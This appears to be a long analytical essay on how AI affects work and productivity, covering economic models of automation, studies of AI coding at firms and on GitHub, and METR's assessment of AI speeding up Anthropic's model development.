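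Other models of linked tasks also produce jumps from smooth progress. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the neighbouring steps, forming an uninterrupted block. Better AI brings little until it is good enough for longer blocks, and then the gains arrive together. *Workflows and Automation* finds a similar delay for a different reason. Doing one task often makes people better at related ones, so to stay good at the rest, they may keep doing work that AI could take over. Automating the first few tasks in such a group then adds little or nothing to output, and automating the others adds more.

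These thresholds may differ from the expert baseline on a test. AI can reach human level on ten tasks at ten different times, and the jump comes when it is good enough at the last few tasks needed for a block or a job.

### Markets where the best result wins

In some markets, the best product can serve everyone. Kremer built partly on Sherwin Rosen's 1981 analysis of superstars, which explains why slightly better performers can earn far more. Customers do not consider several mediocre performances as good as one excellent one, and recordings let one performer reach millions of people at little extra cost.

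Suppose a million listeners would each pay $10 for the best recording of a piece and $8 for the second best, and copies cost nothing to make. If competition drives the price of the second best to zero, the best performer can charge just under $2 and earn almost $2 million, while the other performer earns nothing. In general, the best performer's income is the number of customers multiplied by the difference between what each would pay for the best recording and for the second best, so a thousand more recordings of second-best quality would not change it.

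Suppose someone offers a free AI recording worth $9.90 to each listener. The star can then charge only 10 cents, and her income falls to $100,000 even though she has not lost a customer. If the AI recording is as good as hers, her income falls to zero, and if it is slightly better, it takes the whole market. In such markets, AI has large effects when its quality is just below that of the best person, but hardly any when it only matches the average professional, whose work few people were buying. If several companies offer equally good AI recordings, competition between them passes most of the benefit to listeners.

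Having many copies can still help produce the winning work, because repeated attempts give more results to select from. But the value of that work doesn't depend on how many attempts failed.

### The step at the human error rate

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued on the blog Freedom to Tinker that the value of AI on a task rises in something like a single step. He considers decisions that are either right or wrong, such as recognising a face. If a right answer is worth R, a wrong one is worth W and the AI system's error rate is e, the average value of its decisions is

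R − e(R − W)

People's error rate, h, stays constant, while the system's error rate, e, falls exponentially. Until e drops below h, nobody uses the system and it adds nothing. After that it adds (h − e)(R − W) per decision, which rises quickly at first and then levels off.

If people make mistakes 5% of the time and each mistake costs $100, a perfect AI would save $5 per decision. If the AI's error rate halves every year, it saves $2.50 per decision one year after matching human accuracy and $3.75 after two years. Most of the benefit arrives soon after the AI matches people, even though its error rate falls by the same proportion every year.

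Felten's model omits the cost of making decisions, which can change when the step occurs. If a human decision costs $10 and an AI decision costs almost nothing, AI is worth using once its error rate drops below 15%, about 19 months before it matches people. When it does match them, it saves $10 per decision, and perfect accuracy would save only $5 more. In work like this, low cost matters more than improvements in quality above the human level. If a mistake costs $10,000, however, the $10 saving makes almost no difference, and the time to switch depends on quality.

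The step is also more gradual if workers differ in skill. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model workers of varying skill who can either do a task themselves or delegate it. If the best worker makes mistakes 2.5% of the time and the worst 10%, AI whose error rate halves every year takes two years to go from matching the worst to matching the best. In many of the cases they study, better technology first reduces inequality between workers and then increases it.

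Felten acknowledges that better answers on one task can make other tasks more productive, and that people may use more of something once it improves. His step therefore describes a single task. Many small steps at different times could add up to a smooth curve for a whole economy.

### Scarce and abundant genius

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, ask where an organisation should use its most capable people, and how this changes when AI can do similar work in almost unlimited amounts. They place questions on a line around one question whose answer everybody knows. A routine worker guesses from the known answer, and the guess gets less reliable with distance. A genius can work out an exact answer to any question, but the effort grows with the square of the distance. The value of an answer at distance d is

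- 1 − d/r for a routine worker, and zero beyond distance r
- 1 − ηd² for a human genius
- 1 − η_AI d² for an AI genius

The η terms describe how quickly the required effort grows. Agrawal and colleagues assume that η_AI is at least as large as η, so AI is never more efficient than the best people. The table uses r = 0.25, η = 1 and η_AI = 2, with the most distant questions at a distance of 0.5.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
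|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Without AI, a scarce genius should work on questions at distance 0.25 from the known answer, just where routine workers stop being useful. On easier questions, a routine worker's answer is nearly as good as hers, and harder questions take too much effort. If effort grew much faster with distance, she should work somewhat closer to the known answer.

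With abundant AI geniuses, human geniuses should move to the most distant questions, where their advantage over AI is largest. In the table, this advantage is 0.06 at distance 0.25 and 0.25 at distance 0.5. In the short run, routine workers keep answering the same questions as before, while AI takes over the human geniuses' less distant questions and answers ones that nobody had time for. Once managers reorganise the work, AI completely displaces routine workers if η_AI is no more than 1/r².

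This condition is much easier to meet than the requirement given in the paper's summary, that AI approach the efficiency of human geniuses. In the example, η_AI can be as high as 16, compared with 1 for human geniuses. Agrawal and colleagues assume that r is less than one half, so 1/r² is greater than 4. Any AI genius with η_AI of 4 or less can give answers of some value to every question on the line. An AI system that is useful at the frontier at all would therefore displace every routine worker. However, their calculation leaves out pay and the cost of computing power, and an operator might still prefer a cheap routine answer if it was almost as good.

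The model makes two other simplifications that matter for AI above expert level. First, it leaves out the case of η_AI below η, where the best people would be at a disadvantage on every question except one whose answer is already known, and most of all on the distant questions that they handle in the model. Second, the geniuses' answers disappear after use instead of becoming public knowledge. If the answers remained available, each would make nearby questions easy for routine workers, and abundant AI geniuses could move the frontier as well as work on it.

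### What sets the value of different kinds of work

| Kind of work | What sets its value | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate tasks of adequate quality, such as labelling photographs | Volume | Effective labour |
| Research by many people or copies on overlapping questions | Volume, with diminishing returns | S^λ |
| A job or economy with essential steps that AI can't do | Volume, up to the limit set by the slowest steps | Amdahl's law; Jones and Tonetti |
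| A project that a mistake at any step can spoil | Quality at every step | Kremer |
| A job shared between a person and AI | The quality of both, and how much time AI frees | Gans and Goldfarb |
| Recordings, software and other products that one supplier can copy for everyone | The best result | Rosen's superstar markets |
| Repeated decisions with cheap mistakes | Volume and low cost | Felten's step, with costs added |
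| Repeated decisions with expensive mistakes | Quality compared with people | Felten's step |
| Questions far from existing knowledge | The best available mind, and increasingly volume as AI geniuses become abundant | Agrawal and colleagues |

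## Firms: more output and what became of it

Software companies are a good place to test these models because programmers' tools record most steps from first draft to published product. So far, these records show a large increase in code, a smaller increase in finished software, and no increase in the use of new apps.

### Workers' ratings of AI drafts

AI drafts have to be usable before they can save a firm any work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to rate AI drafts for tasks from their own occupations. The study used 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of jobs, limited to those where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of the tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 responded to them. Workers gave more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9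 without knowing that the drafts came from AI. A 7 meant a manager would accept the draft without edits.

The answers scored at least 7 in 60% of cases. They were at least as good as an average worker's in 49.7% of cases, and better in 27%.

The paper's title contrasts two ways AI could take over work. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding. In a rising tide, success rates improve gradually on short and long tasks together. The ratings fit the rising tide. Success rates were only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, and newer models improved by similar amounts at every length. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

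These data also imply a time horizon that doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's, because the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. With this slope, raising the success rate from 60% to 70% at every length makes the 60% horizon about 40 times as long. Yet the 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates, and they estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

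METR's data give a curve about four times as steep. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the type of task may explain this, since METR's software tasks mostly have definite right answers. A single bug can make a program useless, but a manager may accept a report with one weak paragraph. The survey may also make long tasks look too easy. Each task came with all the information needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, which is too little for a rater to check much of a job that takes days.

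### A company that doubled its pull requests

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, bundles of changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

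The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because it grows with use.

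Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew over the following months. Developers may have become better at using the tools, but the models also improved. He et al. tried to separate the two effects by looking for jumps after new models came out. They found an equally large jump after a made-up release date in August 2025, so the test could not show how much each effect contributed.

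*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides better evidence that the models mattered. The study looked at developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their output fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 arrived. Early users of a 2022 tool whose model stayed the same showed no such rise.

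In METR's 2025 randomised trial, by contrast, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used early-2025 AI tools on mature projects. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain not clearly different from zero.

AI can also write a lot of code without adding much to the total. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates from over 30 million code contributions by 160,000 developers that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly output by only 3.6%. Much of the AI's code may have replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

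He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, had many new repositories and pushed its staff to use AI.

### Who checks the code

Total pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing.

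| Share of pull requests | Before | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, and the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, although they did not go through more rounds of revision.

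The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. But a high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when reviewers approve more pull requests without comment. The share of reversals can also fall while mistakes increase. By April 2026, AI use had raised reversals per developer about 1.4-fold, but the number of all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Neither measure would detect code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

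Review may be thinning elsewhere too, though the evidence is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Colleagues reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use. This gap disappears when the study weights its figures by contributor, so a few very prolific people probably account for it. Among the study's "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate was already only about 50% before coding agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%.

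*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the author. Projects accepted such work from occasional contributors faster and with less scrutiny than work from their core members.

### From code to finished software

Demirer and colleagues traced the gain through later stages of software development, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main code-sharing website. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active on the same date a year earlier. They avoided comparisons with developers from the same year because many of those developers were probably using AI privately.

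The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete a whole task alone.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
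|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The paper's headline figures, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, come from the last column. They slightly exaggerate the contrast because the releases figure excludes autonomous agents. Without those agents, commits rose by 145%. The sums also combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with others who adopted agents in 2025, so they do not describe any one group of developers.

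The 180% is also an average of each developer's percentage gain, which gives a lot of weight to people who write little code. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217%, but that was less than one extra commit a week. The most active quarter gained 62%, or about 13 extra commits a week. When developers are weighted by how much they write, total commits rose by roughly 70%, compared with the 109% in the table.

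Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look productive. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run on any computer. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if that whole increase came from when they adopted it, most of the effect of supervised agents would remain.

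The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and new Android apps recovered slightly after years of decline. But in all three stores, the total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps and extensions received in their first three months stayed flat or fell.

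The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the extra apps are failing to reach users, and they rule out that people benefited by finding apps that suited them better. This seems too strong, because if the number of new apps doubled while that share rose, the number with at least ten ratings would still have grown by a third. Some users may also have found a better app without the total number of ratings rising.

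### The price of a task

The cost of running AI limits how much extra output a firm can afford. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Claude Code spending per pull request rose from about $1.60 to $19. If AI caused the whole increase in pull requests, each additional one cost about $45, not counting the time people spent on it. That is probably less than an hour of an engineer's pay, but the cost was rising fast.

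*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Yet the cost of running the benchmarks has stayed the same or risen, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. A firm can therefore buy five to ten times as much work for the same money if it is satisfied with last year's performance, but it may save nothing if it always wants the best model.

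*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tries to measure the price of a completed task. It multiplies a model's price per token (a word or part of a word) by the number of tokens the model writes on a fixed set of tests, then adjusts for quality. If the price per token falls by 80% but the model writes five times as many tokens, the task costs the same as before.

The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the price per task rose or fell. About two thirds of the observations rely on token counts from a later date. The estimates also cover only 14 of the 87 models that other research on AI prices places on its cost frontier between April 2025 and July 2026, too few to test the fall in prices along that frontier. The price per task may therefore have fallen steeply without showing up in the second study, so the two studies need not conflict.

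### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues think a bottleneck best explains the small rise in releases. From the autocomplete results, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and the human work that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. At an elasticity of 0.25, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59%. They assumed the same elasticity at every stage, so this is a rough figure.

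If bottlenecks are the main cause, releases should increase as AI takes over more of the later steps. An early sign of this is that autonomous agents increased pull requests more than they increased commits. But the company that He and colleagues studied relieved its bottleneck partly by having people check less. Any harm from that would reduce the gain, and may take years to appear.

The gains may also need more time. Demirer and colleagues followed developers for 30 weeks after adoption, and a large product can take longer than that to finish. The increase in releases built up gradually, as one would expect if finished software lags behind code. In that case, early adopters should keep releasing more even if the tools stop improving.

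A less hopeful possibility is that much of the extra output is worth little. Agents tend to write wordier code, which may be why lines of code rose so much more than commits. At He and colleagues' company, AI use had raised the number of bug fixes 2.6-fold by April 2026, more than any other kind of work. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a fix than with a new feature, which is weak evidence against the idea that the fixes repaired new faults.

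App downloads can't show whether the extra software is any good, because people have limited time to look for new apps. Twice as many good apps could compete for the same number of users. Software that companies write for their own staff would be a better test, since staff don't have to find it in a store. Demirer and colleagues' data leave out such software, and neither they nor He and colleagues measured what the additional code earned or saved.

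## Scientific and AI research: measured speed-up and its limits

At an AI company, much of the extra code goes into developing the next model, so its value should show in how fast the models improve. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 looking for this effect at Anthropic and concluded in a 5 November report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mainly because of AI. But records from OpenAI and Google suggest that agents complete their staff's research tasks reliably only when the tasks are very short.

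### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to long extracts from the report, posted on the blog thezvi, Anthropic shared information including test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, staff numbers, spending on agents, and about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public.

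The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast, based partly on evidence it could not publish. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

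The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure by including newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October. Thezvi notes that one could argue from the public models alone that progress stepped up once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

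Ord raises a similar objection, according to Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, an organisation concerned with AI safety. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. If a company normally gains 10 points a year and one unusually large run adds another 5, it gains 15 points that year without any change in its underlying pace. After allowing for such a gain, Ord puts the acceleration at about 1.4.

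METR varied the statistical methods and benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version still gave a figure of around two. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the test scores. This is a fair defence of METR, but outsiders still have no way to choose between 1.4 and 2.

The choice of comparison period may also exaggerate the change. METR compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which began six months before the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI found that scores rise two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among other models. If a company gained 6 points a year for half of the earlier period and 14 for the other half, its average would be 10. If it kept gaining 14 a year afterward, it would seem to have accelerated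 1.4-fold without any new cause. This example leaves out the jump in scores when reasoning models first appeared, which would have raised the earlier average. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. Catching up would explain why the best ECI score from any company has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024. But Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026, so catching up can't explain much of what Anthropic gained after that. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but said the check convinced him.

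### How METR attributed the speed-up to AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure that Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* describes as subjective. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, it would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. After the report, he said he had been seriously wrong.

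METR reached its estimate partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that growth in training compute did not accelerate. Rodriguez explains that a burst of hiring, a large new data source or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it has lasted so long. The timing is also consistent with the estimate, since scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

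In interviews, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. One researcher said people found promising directions because they "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work by August, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

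The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR also believes that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI's contribution has grown since then while the overall pace stayed at about twice the old one, the other causes must have faded at a similar rate, which is possible but would be a coincidence. Alternatively, the pace may still be rising. In its summary, METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further, and warns that its estimate could be too low if it has underweighted these signs.

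A breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms would be a good check on the 80% figure, but Anthropic redacted it, along with estimates of the speed-up in training, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepts that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check. METR agrees that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. The METR staff who saw the evidence still disagree among themselves, though most accept the estimate of about two.

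*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress", which triggers extra security commitments. First, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, or Anthropic must expect it to become so. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI rather than from other inputs such as computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions.

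In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR calculated 1.97-fold from the private data, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". A few days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned stock-market launch that it might soon meet the definition. According to Rodriguez, a later filing acknowledges that it has. This admission obliges Anthropic to spend more on security, but faster progress may also appeal to investors, so it is hard to say which way the company's incentives would bias its statements.

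### Did spending cause the acceleration?

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions a similar objection from other sceptics, who point out that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

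A rise in spending does not by itself explain why progress sped up. If every tripling of inputs adds the same number of points to the index, a company that triples its inputs each year makes steady progress. To double its pace, it would have to increase them ninefold each year. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the longer-term growth of Anthropic's revenue at about tenfold a year. Steady tenfold growth in spending would be very fast, but it would not make progress accelerate. But spending need not follow revenue, and a company that is about to raise a lot of money can increase its spending much faster than its sales.

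METR's confidence about training compute does not rule out this explanation. A company also spends money on experiments, data, salaries and running agents for its own staff, and spending on any of these could have grown faster even if training compute did not. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because, with diminishing returns, it would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs.

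Spending on agents can also be counted in two ways. If a laboratory spends $100 million on running Claude for its researchers, an economist can record the spending as an increase in inputs, while METR can record the results as a contribution from AI, and both would be correct. To separate the two, we would need to estimate how much progress the same $100 million would have bought in salaries or experiments. That estimate depends on figures for spending on agents, which METR saw but the public cannot see.

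### Twelvefold productivity and eightfold code

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

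People also judge their own speed poorly. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of METR's 2025 trial, in which AI made experienced developers 19% slower. Afterwards, the developers believed it had cut their working time by 20%, so they had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce a reported factor of 12 only to 8, so it can't be the whole explanation. The tools have also improved a great deal since then.

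A larger problem may be that AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher who asks Claude for eleven extra charts, each of which would have taken her a day, could say that she did twelve days' work in one. But without Claude she would have made only one chart. Researchers therefore need to ask about speed and value separately, as METR (2026) did in a survey published in May. Respondents still have trouble answering such complex numerical questions accurately.

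METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly doubts a reported fourfold gain. It suggests that well-informed employees who have considered the question in detail would put AI's benefit closer to that of working 1.5 times as fast.

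Even if a twelvefold figure is accurate, the overall pace of work may only have doubled. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. The polls would be more useful if they asked employees how much of their week the gain applied to.

Records of how much code people ship don't depend on anyone's memory, but they don't measure how valuable the code is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic models, an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher can achieve. Others at METR disagree with him.

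In one common model, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power s, where s is the share of the work that consists of coding. If s is one third, eight times as much code doubles output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. If s is one fifth, the same increase in code raises output only 1.5-fold.

Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before 2025. This is doubtful because agents tend to write wordier code. If Anthropic's code is now twice as wordy, the real increase is fourfold, and with s at one third, output rises 1.6-fold. That is close to the factor of 1.7 that METR's estimates imply, but the two figures measure different things. Researchers may get more done without models improving at the same rate, for example if they have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

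### Agents on real research tasks

OpenAI and Google have published a different kind of evidence: how often agents complete tasks that arise in the companies' own work. Google DeepMind's chart, released with its model Gemini 4 Argon, covers a single period. In September, OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July, which it extended in November with more detail and a revised method.

Naam reads these data as showing that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's public tasks and the models' index scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI (about nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (about six hours). He concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

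Much of the difference may come from how the companies and METR measure human time. METR times people who do not know the project, while the tasks at OpenAI and Google come from the companies' own work. On METR's own code, familiarity made people 5 to 18 times as fast. If it matters as much here, Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps shrink to roughly twofold to eightfold.

Stricter grading could account for the rest. A study in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The benchmark estimates are also extrapolations, since the longest 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

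### Checking the 16-minute figure

OpenAI reports a figure below 16 minutes. Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. This adjustment is reasonable, but it has a large effect at 80% success. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall.

The size of the effect depends on how quickly success falls with task length. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours. Combined with Naam's figure of 80% at 16 minutes, this implies a slope of about 0.6 in METR's formula. The slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1, so the agents' curve is fairly flat. The table applies the 0.6 slope to an agent that completes 80% of possible tasks at 16 minutes, and shows the horizons a company would measure if some of the tasks it assigned were impossible.

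| Impossible tasks | Measured 80% horizon | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 161 minutes |
| 5% | 10 minutes | 135 minutes |
| 10% | 5 minutes | 111 minutes |
| 15% | under 2 minutes | 89 minutes |
| 20% | none | 69 minutes |

If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the agent would never reach 80% success at any task length, but its 50% horizon would still be more than an hour. The 80% horizon depends heavily on the quality of the tasks, especially if a company does not know how many were faulty. Naam adjusts only OpenAI's figure, so the difference between 16 minutes and Google's 9 minutes may be weak evidence of which company has better agents.

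The same problem affects the trend. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict. But researchers probably give agents vaguer assignments as the agents improve. If the share of impossible tasks rose from 5% to 10%, the measured 80% horizon would halve, which would cancel out a doubling in ability.

OpenAI's results look much better on longer tasks. Between March and October, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled, and the odds of success nearly tripled. This implies that horizons doubled about every three months with a slope of 0.6, or every four and a half months with a slope of 1. METR's public tasks give a doubling time within this range, 3.6 months. OpenAI's data support Naam's claim that AI is reliable only on short tasks, but they don't show that progress on real research tasks is slow in general.

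### How unreliable agents can speed up research

As with freelance jobs, an agent that often fails can still save a researcher time if its work is quick to check. Suppose she needs 20 minutes to set up a three-hour task for the agent and check the result, and does the task herself when the agent fails. An agent with a 46% success rate then lets her get through such tasks about one and a half times as fast.

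The gain is larger when she has more ideas than she can test. In three hours and 20 minutes, she could set up and check ten such experiments and expect four or five to work technically. She could complete only one by hand in that time. The extra results are valuable only if the ideas were worth testing and she can recognise a faulty experiment in the time allowed. For a laboratory, computing power may become the limit.

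Agents can reliably complete only short tasks and still help double the pace of model improvement. Naam measures what agents can do without help, while METR estimates how much faster a company improves its models when people and agents work together. The figures also come from different companies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable task records. If it did, readers could check whether its agents are more reliable than those at OpenAI and Google, or whether its staff get more from similar agents.

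In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues had two agents run whole research projects on questions from unpublished papers, then asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Better engineering alone would probably not have saved the projects, because the agents also gave up on new approaches early and left much of their budget unused. A researcher who could redirect them after a day might have got much more out of the same work.

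Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI mostly helps people do research and does not yet make the most important contributions alone. The result also suggests that a company could double its pace well before its agents can replace a researcher.

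### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

If better models speed up research, the next models should arrive sooner and speed it up again. METR found no convincing sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

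Rodriguez describes what could happen if the acceleration kept growing. Two years of progress at the old pace now take one year. The next two years' worth could take six months, then three months, then six weeks. These later steps would take no more than another year in total, however many there were. Cotra similarly finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

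But each advance may also be harder to make than the last, and the models' help has to outweigh this. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper by Cunningham and colleagues that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. In a simple version of the problem, each generation of models speeds up research by a factor a, and the next generation takes d times as much work as the one before. Then

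time for the next generation = time for the last one × d/a

If a is greater than d, each generation takes less time than the one before. If d is greater, each takes longer, even though every model makes research more productive. Suppose a generation takes six months and each one speeds up research by 50%. If the next generation requires 40% more work, it will take 5.6 months, and if it requires 60% more, it will take 6.4 months. A small difference in how quickly research gets harder therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

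Even a self-sustaining acceleration may be gradual. With 40% more work per generation, the interval would take ten more generations, or about three and a half years, to shrink from six months to three. Rodriguez's sequence moves much faster because the pace doubles at every step.

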